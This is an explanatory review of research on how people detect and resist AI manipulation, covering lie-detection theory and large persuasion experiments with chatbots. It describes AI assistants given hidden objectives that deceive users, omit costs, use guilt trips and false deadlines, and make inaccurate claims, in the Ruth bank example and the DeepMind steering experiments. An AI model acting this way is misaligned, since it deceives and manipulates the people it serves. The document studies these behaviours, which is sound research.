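# How Well People Detect and Resist Manipulation by AI

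## What counts as manipulation, detection and resistance

Manipulation by artificial intelligence is influence in which an AI system changes what a person believes or does by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask them about money, health, work and loneliness, and whoever controls a model's instructions can give it a goal that the user never sees. Relevant research comes from several fields. Philosophers debate what manipulation is, psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people spot lies, marketing scholars study how shoppers handle sales tactics, and AI researchers now run experiments in which thousands of people talk to persuasive chatbots.

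These fields use the same words differently, and this alone explains some of the apparent disagreement about whether people can withstand AI influence.

### One question about savings, answered several ways

Suppose Ruth has £8,000 in an easy-access account that pays 4% a year, and she asks her bank's AI assistant whether to move it. The bank has instructed the assistant to steer customers into its two-year fixed account, which pays 4.5% and charges £180 for early withdrawal. Ruth does not know about this instruction. It is a hidden objective, which is a goal that someone has given the AI, or that the AI has acquired in training, without the user's knowledge.

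Persuasion is any communication that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the word in this broad sense and treats manipulation as one part of it. So anything the assistant writes to get Ruth to choose the fixed account is persuasion, whether good or bad.

Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. In this version, the reply states openly that the bank wants Ruth to take the fixed account. It gives both rates, calculates the difference as £40 a year, mentions the £180 charge and asks whether she might need the money within two years. Ruth can check every figure. If she has a roof to replace next spring, this information gives her a reason to decline, and she does.

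In the deceptive version, the reply says she can withdraw the money at any time at no cost. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. A reply can deceive without containing a false sentence. If it gives the higher rate, describes the account as just as safe as her present one and leaves out the charge, she will form much the same belief.

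Other manipulation involves no false belief. Suppose Ruth mentioned earlier that her father died in debt. The AI brings him up, says that people who put off financial decisions often leave the problem to their children, and adds that the rate is only available until midnight. All of this may be true, but it has no bearing on whether a two-year account suits her. It works by making her frightened and hurried.

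Coercion changes a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. For example, suppose the assistant blocks all transfers out of Ruth's account until she signs. She understands what is happening, but signing is her only tolerable choice. People can almost always tell when they are being coerced.

Plenty of influence falls between these cases. The bank might send Ruth a form with the fixed account already ticked, which is a nudge, a change in how her options are presented. Philosophers have not settled which nudges are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% survive an operation, knowing that the patient would be less likely to agree on hearing that 10% die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to put one of them first. The entry also notes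 that dressing up for an interview influences people without giving them much of a reason, and it would be odd to call that manipulation. The same is probably true of a friendly tone in a chatbot's reply. An experimenter's definition of manipulation will be too broad if it covers all non-rational influence, and too narrow if it covers only false statements, since it would then miss the remark about Ruth's father.

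### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

One influential definition of manipulation requires that it be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. Their companion paper adds that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target remains unaware of it.

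The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, but he also gives the best reason for holding it. In *(Online) Manipulation*, he explains that a theory has to distinguish manipulation from both ordinary influence and coercion. If the target can see the influence, it is hard to explain what was wrong when she goes along willingly, and the case starts to look like coercion when she goes along unwillingly. Requiring concealment avoids both problems.

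But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels guilty and cancels her trip. In another case, from Moti Gorin, an employee competing for a promotion wants his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, and he does not hide his reason.

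The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is obvious. This challenges the fallback claim that manipulators must hide their intention, even if they don't hide their influence. Whether nagging is manipulation is debatable. The entry describes accounts on which non-coercive pressure is enough, accounts based on trickery, and a minority view that no definition will cover every case. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether the method shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants.

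If manipulation counts as successful only while it stays hidden, then nobody can detect successful manipulation, and a detection rate of zero would follow from the definition alone. It is better to define manipulation by how it works and use experiments to measure how often people notice it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It lists hiddenness as one mark of manipulation, along with exploiting vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, and does not require all of them at once.

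Intention raises a similar difficulty because many definitions, including Google DeepMind's, refer to deliberately circumventing a person's reasoning, and it is far from clear when a language model does anything deliberately. A definition based on deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning can leave that question open, so it applies to Ruth's conversation whether the goal came from the bank's instructions or emerged in training.

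### Three questions about the same conversation

Whether the conversation influenced Ruth, whether she noticed the attempt, and whether it would have influenced her less if she had noticed are separate questions. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to the others.

Detection is correctly noticing an influence attempt and, ideally, its aim. Resistance is being swayed less by an attempt, whether or not the person notices it. A person can do both, either one alone, or neither, as the table shows. For cases where Ruth noticed the attempt, the third column shows whether noticing made a difference.

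| Did it move her? | Did she notice? | Does noticing reduce the effect? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The reply leaves out the charge and she opens the account. Had she known of the sales instruction, she would have looked up the terms. |
| Yes | No | No | She opens the account for the extra £40 a year. Had she known of the instruction, she would have shrugged and signed. |
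| Yes | Yes | Yes | She sees that the assistant is pushing the product and moves £3,000 instead of £8,000. |
| Yes | Yes | No | She recognises the remark about her father as a guilt trip. It stings anyway, and she moves the lot. |
| No | No | Yes | She leaves her money alone out of inertia. Had she noticed the push, she would have come to dislike the fixed account. |
| No | No | No | She needs the money for the roof, so no reply could have moved her. |
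| No | Yes | Yes | She spots the push, checks the charge and turns down an account that she would otherwise have opened. |
| No | Yes | No | She spots the push, but the roof had already settled the matter. |

Knowing only that Ruth kept her money, a researcher cannot tell whether she was wary of the AI or needed the money to fix a leaking roof. Asking her afterwards whether she noticed anything helps establish whether she detected the manipulation, but not whether detecting it changed her decision, because that depends on what she would have done if she had not noticed. Testing this requires randomly assigning customers to two groups, telling one about the AI's sales instruction, and comparing how much each group's decisions shift.

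Researchers usually measure how far people's views move by the attitude shift, which is the change in a person's agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, generally relative to a control group. If customers who talk to the assistant go from 40 to 60 on "a fixed account is right for my savings", and customers who read a neutral leaflet go from 40 to 45, the shift is 15 points. A smaller shift in one group than in another indicates greater resistance. Researchers also distinguish a model's propensity, how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, how far its conversations change beliefs or behaviour, and a model can score high on one and low on the other.

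If Ruth gets the honest version of the reply and still reports manipulation, she has raised a false alarm. Someone who distrusts every answer will catch every steered one but also reject all the good advice. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate.

Ruth's beliefs about the assistant also matter. A setting is cooperative if the person believes the AI is working for them, and adversarial if they know or assume that its goal conflicts with theirs, whatever the model's instructions are. Ruth's chat about savings is therefore cooperative even though the bank has a hidden objective, while haggling with the same assistant over a late-payment fee would be adversarial. Telling her that she is talking to an AI (identity disclosure) would not by itself change the setting, but telling her what the bank has instructed it to get her to do (intent disclosure) very likely would.

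### How people judge a speaker

Three bodies of theory describe what people do when somebody tells them something. All of them grew up around human speakers.

In truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) proposes that people presume others are honest, usually without thinking about it. This is sensible because most communication is honest and checking everything would make conversation impossibly slow, but it leaves people vulnerable to the occasional liar. They stop presuming honesty when something prompts doubt, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that is inconsistent or contradicts what they know, or a warning from a third party. Ruth has none of these prompts in her conversation unless she thinks about how banks make money.

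*Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with a rival explanation of the same trusting behaviour, Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account. On Street's account, people have no built-in default. They use whatever information they have, in a roughly Bayesian way, and when a message offers no useful clue they rely on what they know about the situation, which usually favours honesty. The two accounts agree on much of what people will do, but they might differ over AI. If Street is right, learning that chatbots often carry sales instructions should by itself make people more doubtful in general. On Levine's view, that knowledge could have no effect until something in the conversation brought it to mind.

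*Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 paper by the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues, puts more weight on people's defences. It argues that communication could not have lasted among humans if listeners routinely lost by it, so people must have ways of guarding against misinformation. They assess whether the speaker is knowledgeable and well-meaning, and they assess the content, chiefly by whether it fits what they already believe. Vigilance in this sense differs from distrust, because people could not safely trust others without it.

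Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's co-authors, developed the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He reviewed propaganda, election campaigns, advertising and demagogues and concluded that mass persuasion mostly fails, except where it tells people what they already think or gives them decent reasons. In his view, people err more through stubbornness than gullibility. This usefully corrects the picture of a helpless public, but much of his evidence comes from broadcast messages, which are the same for everyone and cannot reply. It is uncertain how far that evidence applies to a partner who responds to each objection as it comes. Vigilance towards content also depends on knowing something about the subject, so Ruth cannot notice that the charge is missing if she has never heard of such a charge.

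The third theory comes from consumer research. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the persuasion knowledge model in 1994, in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. Persuasion knowledge is a person's understanding that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. People build it up over a lifetime of dealing with advertisements, salespeople and persuasive relatives, and use it together with what they know about the topic and the particular persuader. Friestad and Wright's most useful idea here is the change of meaning. Once a shopper recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, they no longer take it as a compliment, and they see everything else the seller has said differently. In the same way, Ruth takes the remark about her father as sympathy until she recognises it as a technique.

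Friestad and Wright treated recognizing persuasion as distinct from refusing it. They described people coping with persuasion in pursuit of their own goals. Someone who sees through a pitch may still buy because the product is good (the fourth row of the table) or because the pitch is agreeable (the third row). Their model also suggests why AI might be harder for people to deal with. Ruth has met many salespeople, but she has had much less practice with a machine that answers questions all day, often well, and occasionally tries to sell something.

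### The baseline from human lie detection

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is the source of the most quoted figure on how well people detect deceit. It pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, in real time and without special aids or training. Their average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the 292 groups that made simple lie-or-truth judgments, giving more weight to the more precise results barely changes the average, from 53.98% to 53.46%. The most accurate group reached 73%.

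Across the studies Bond and DePaulo analysed, people correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they lean towards believing what they hear. Bond and DePaulo also calculated d′, which measures how well people can tell lies from truths, separately from their general inclination to say "lie" or "truth". Zero means no ability, and they found 0.24. Groups that caught more of the lies also tended to accuse more of the truth-tellers (a correlation of −0.53), which Bond and DePaulo attributed to differences in suspicion rather than skill. A warning that only makes people more suspicious could therefore be expected to increase both the lies they catch and their false alarms.

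There also doesn't seem to be a minority who are especially good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a follow-up analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that individual judges' scores were close to the average. The best individual rate, about 75%, was no higher than luck would produce among so many people, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) discusses one proposed explanation, that people have a false stereotype of liars. They look for fidgeting and averted eyes, which nervous people also show when telling the truth. The other explanation is that liars show few signs of lying. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw silent video did worst, at about chance, and judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who had both sound and picture. Not seeing a face in a text chat therefore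 probably doesn't make lies much harder to detect.

The 54% figure doesn't show how often people will notice AI manipulation. Researchers asked these judges to look for lies, but Ruth gets no such instruction. The judges also had to decide whether a statement was true, while the appeal to Ruth's fear contains nothing false. Most judges were strangers to the speaker, the typical message lasted 52 seconds, and the speaker was talking to the judge in fewer than one group in ten. A conversation with an assistant may last an hour, and Ruth can stop in the middle to look up the charge.

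The proportion of lies also affects how often accusations are right. In 343 of the 384 groups, exactly half the messages were lies, a design that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines using truth-default theory. If one message in ten were a lie and people judged lies and truths as accurately as before, then out of 1,000 messages they would catch 47 of the 100 lies and mistake 351 of the 900 truths for lies. Only about 12% of their accusations would be right. The same calculation applies to manipulation if most AI answers are honest.

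The truth default might be stronger or weaker when the speaker is a machine. In a summary of his own work, Levine formulates it for occasions "when humans communicate with other humans." Bond and DePaulo suspect that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because doing so brands the speaker a liar. Ruth has no such reason to spare a chatbot's feelings, so she could be quicker to accuse it. But she may believe that software has no motive to mislead her, which would make her slower. Deciding between these possibilities requires experiments with AI speakers, because the human baseline comes from people judging other people.

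## Measuring how far AI systems can move people

Most experiments with AI speakers have measured how far a conversation moves people, but not whether they notice. They usually report the change in attitude in points. Good arguments and tricks both add to this change, so a large shift is not in itself evidence of manipulation. Some studies find AI no more persuasive than people, while others report shifts of more than 25 points, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

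### From two ratings to one number

In the standard procedure, a participant reads a statement, such as "Britain should lower the voting age to 16", and rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a group. Some participants talk to an AI instructed to persuade them, others may talk to a human with the same task, and a control group chats about a neutral topic. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from each of the other groups' averages.

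Suppose every group starts at 45. People who talked to the AI finish at 60, people who talked to a human finish at 55, and the control group finishes at 47. Compared with the control group, the AI's effect is 13 points and the human's is 8, a difference of 5. Without a control group, the two points that people gained anyway would have counted as persuasion.

Researchers usually do this subtraction in a regression that also adjusts for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise. The regression should also account for persuaders who take part in more than one conversation, because twenty conversations with one talented debater are weaker evidence about debaters in general than one conversation with each of twenty debaters.

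*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, from Stanford Sociology, describes experiments that used this design in late 2022, before today's chatbots. In them, 4,829 Americans rated a policy, read a short message and rated the policy again. The language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and ordinary people wrote the others. Control groups read unrelated text. Most of the newer studies below use a live conversation instead of a written message.

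### Choices that change the answer

If the control group only rates the statement twice, the comparison will include any effect of typing to a chatbot for ten minutes, such as boredom or a better mood. Giving the control group a neutral chat with an AI removes this problem. But participants who have just read ten minutes of argument for votes at 16 can still guess what answer the researchers might want and give it to please them, and the control group gets no such cue. Surveys months later help, since few people would keep up that politeness for so long.

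How an AI compares with human persuaders also depends on who those people are and what they stand to gain. An AI that is more persuasive than a paragraph written by a volunteer might still be less persuasive than a professional with money at stake.

The choice of issue matters because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has only five points left to move. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, picked their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate. Across their experiments, conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2. A headline that gives either figure without saying which group it describes will mislead. People also hold some opinions more loosely than others. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*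 reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points on legalising psychedelics in an American experiment, far more than chatbots achieved on the choice between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

Single messages are easy to test and control, but they don't let a model respond to objections. In the levers study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points. These are gains of 41% and 52%, so a test that uses only single messages can miss about a third of the effect the same model has in conversation. Such a test can also rank models' persuasiveness differently. Bocconi University describes an experiment in which Oxford researchers showed nearly 26,000 Americans short messages, including some from 24 language models, and concluded that making models bigger would not by itself make them dramatically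 more persuasive, though size seems to matter more in conversation.

The last choice is whether to measure what people say or what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both among 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked to sign. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

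The second study also compared eight strategies. Instructing the model to supply information about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. This makes sense if changing someone's mind and getting a sympathiser to act are different tasks.

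Hackenburg and colleagues warn that attitude studies may generalise poorly to behaviour, because effects on attitudes and behaviour were not significantly correlated across their experimental conditions (0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second). This evidence is limited because the correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, and there were only 15 conditions in the first study and eight in the second. With eight data points, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The change in which strategy worked best is better evidence that researchers should measure behaviour directly.

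### Experts against AI

The most demanding comparison with human persuaders so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. The researchers ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper appeared in June 2026, and its revised version adds a follow-up survey from September.

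In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions, then had a text conversation with a persuader that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

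The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They chose their "selected laypeople" through a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants. Every elite debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which positions to argue, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

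| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Shift over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, with £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, up to £1,000 for the top four, about £8 a conversation | Four days' notice and the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 a conversation | Three weeks' notice, eight paid hours of research, five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
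| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and the same prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's own effect was about 12.9 points, which is the sum of the last two columns. In the debaters' row, for example, that is 8.3 plus a gap of 4.6, and the other rows give the same total to within rounding. The best human group achieved a little under two-thirds of the AI's effect, and random laypeople a little over a third. The AI's lead over each human group has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups.

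Averages could hide a few highly persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of the 275 laypeople and debaters. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points. In the same analysis, the AI's effect, estimated separately in each study, was 13.9 points.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions they could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and look through their old transcripts, which showed how far each conversation had moved the other person. At any point in a transcript they could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI within each study went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

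Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did far more to close the gap. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds and write messages of roughly the debaters' length. The difference between these AIs and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.

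That result suggests the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say in the time available. With the slower AI, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

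But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation. The slower AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them. Humans may persuade more with each claim, or reading speed and length may matter separately from the facts. The tie does make it less likely that the AI has a psychological technique that skilled people lack.

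In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3p per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6p.

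The AI raised more than three times as much as the canvassers, although the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5% to 11.6%. The canvassers also had to type, which is probably not how most of them usually raise money. Still, the result suggests that AI can change what people do as well as what they say on a questionnaire.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

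The expert study used a prompt found to be effective in an earlier experiment, the levers study. In that experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. They varied the models, the models' training and the instructions to estimate what each contributed to persuasion.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But this trend was clear only among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Size was a poor predictor of how persuasive the companies' own finished products were. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference presumably came from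 post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text.

The researchers also tried training chatbots to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. The effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain for the companies' own models was about 0.6 points. Since a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, restricting access to the largest models would not stop many people from using persuasive AI.

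Personalisation added surprisingly little: 0.43 points on average, and no more than one point with any method. Some chatbots received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. Akbulut and colleagues describe the wider findings on personalisation as conflicting, since an earlier study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better. The levers study can't show what an AI could do with years of someone's private conversations, because its chatbots had no such data.

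Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight prompts, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to start by drawing out the listener's own views, worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

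The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the advantage of the information prompt is a causal effect. It is less certain that the additional claims produced this advantage, because a prompt that adds facts may also change the length and tone of a reply. The expert study has the same weakness, since slowing the AI also changed the length of its replies and the number of claims it made. The quantity of information is the best-supported explanation for AI's effect on attitudes, but neither experiment fully isolates it.

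When models made more claims, they also made more inaccurate ones. Overall, 81% of the claims in the levers study were accurate, but instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, people's views shifted by an average of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. (AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, one of the senior researchers, giving 25 points for this group.) Instructing one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion.

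### Voters and candidates

Well-known politicians are a harder test than policy statements. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in three national elections. The American experiment had 2,306 participants and took place before the 2024 election, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The model had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the other person's views. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations lasted about six minutes, and the bots had little effect on people who already preferred the candidate being promoted.

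A chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shifts were about ten points. The American shifts may have been smaller because Trump had been in the news every day for years and voters had less to learn, but the experiments didn't test this.

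A shift of several points in how warmly someone feels about a candidate may not change their vote. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand says that about one person in 25 in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland switched their stated voting intention, and he notes that intentions are not votes. This happened even though participants knew in advance that they would be speaking with an AI. Bots told to avoid facts were far less persuasive, which fits the levers study's finding about information.

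### How long the effects last

Much of the effect disappears within a month. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained when researchers contacted participants again a month later. In the American voter experiment, about a third remained, according to Rand.

The expert study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

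These figures suggest that opinions move back quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. In the expert study, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and issues. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

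Two points out of a hundred is a small change for one person, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes, and many people talk to chatbots every day. It is an open question whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect, increase it or make people tired of the argument. The answer matters more for everyday influence than the size of the first shift.

### Why an earlier review found a tie

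Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. They combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. To combine results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between the AI's average and the humans' average divided by the spread (standard deviation) of people's scores, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If scores on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, a g of 0.02 would be half a point.

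This finding conflicts with the expert study, where AI beat even ordinary people by 8.2 points. It is consistent with the voter experiments, which compared AI with no persuasion, because an AI can move people ten points and still tie with a human who also moves them ten.

The difference in results probably comes from the AI, since the humans in the earlier studies can hardly have been so much more persuasive than the experts in the later one. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven involved a single message, usually of fewer than 200 words. If AI's main advantage is how much it can say, a test that gives both sides one short message removes most of that advantage. This is probably also why the AI in the expert study lost its lead when it had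 to write at human speed and length.

Conversation does not explain everything. In the meta-analysis, the difference between conversations and single messages was not statistically significant when considered alone. It became large when Hölbling and colleagues also accounted for the model and the topic, but they were then estimating six quantities from 12 results. The same calculation made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason to distrust it. About three-quarters of the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies, so the average of 0.02 does not describe any particular situation well. A tie was a fair summary of early models writing short texts, but it no longer describes what current models can do in a long text conversation.

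### What text-only tests leave out

The conversations in these studies were all written, which is where the AI's speed counts most. People speak faster than they type, and listeners can only take in speech so fast, so a spoken conversation could remove much of the AI's advantage in how much it can say. Humans could also use their voice, face and presence, though it is uncertain how much this would help them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study that found only a small advantage for political messages on video over text, and another in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

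The chat software may also have held the human persuaders back. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and it did not let them type while the other person was writing. A real fundraiser or campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. The participants had also chosen to take paid online surveys and had agreed to sit through the conversation. This is one reason Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, may be right to doubt that these effects will carry over easily to the outside world.

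The two sides were also strangers. People give more weight to a friend or a family doctor than to an anonymous debater, so the AI might not outperform people whom the audience already trusts. The experiments may also underestimate AI's persuasiveness, because participants had no history with the chatbot. Ruth, by contrast, may have been getting useful answers from her bank's assistant for years before it recommended the fixed account.

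## Telling manipulation apart from persuasive argument

An assistant that tells Ruth about the withdrawal charge and one that hides it could produce the same attitude shift, so researchers also examine how the model persuades. They mark every reply in the transcripts that contains a tactic from a prepared list, such as a guilt trip or a false deadline. This measures the model's propensity to use these tactics, which they can compare with its efficacy. So far the connection between the two looks weak, so developers probably can't estimate a model's effect on people from transcripts alone, without recruiting thousands of participants.

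### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

Akbulut and colleagues measured both for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (Britain, the United States and India), and put each participant in one of three conditions at random:

- With explicit steering, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
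- With a covert goal only, the model had no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- With information cards, participants turned over six short written arguments and did not talk to an AI.

The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to biased written material. This is a harder test than comparing the conversation with a neutral chat.

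Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. In the policy experiments they considered a national issue, such as reforming India's farm subsidies. In finance they divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between a stronger and a gentler food supplement. They could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also commit real bonus money by donating to a campaign group, staking it on their investment plan or buying a trial of the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the group, the funds and the supplements were fictitious.

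The table shows three of the four outcomes as percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who started against the option that the AI or cards favoured. "Grew much surer" covers people who started neutral or in favour, and counts those who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Covert goal only | Information cards |
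|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy | Grew much surer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy | Committed money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Grew much surer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Committed money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Grew much surer | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Committed money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

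Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make a difference look larger than percentages do. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 327 to 175 with explicit steering and 153 to 282 with cards. That is an odds ratio of 3.44, but the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high with explicit steering as with cards.

The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where the version with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. But the health cards, which took the form of reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the policy or finance cards did, so the AI was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable. With only a covert goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's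 built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging. Given these differences, the results don't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health.

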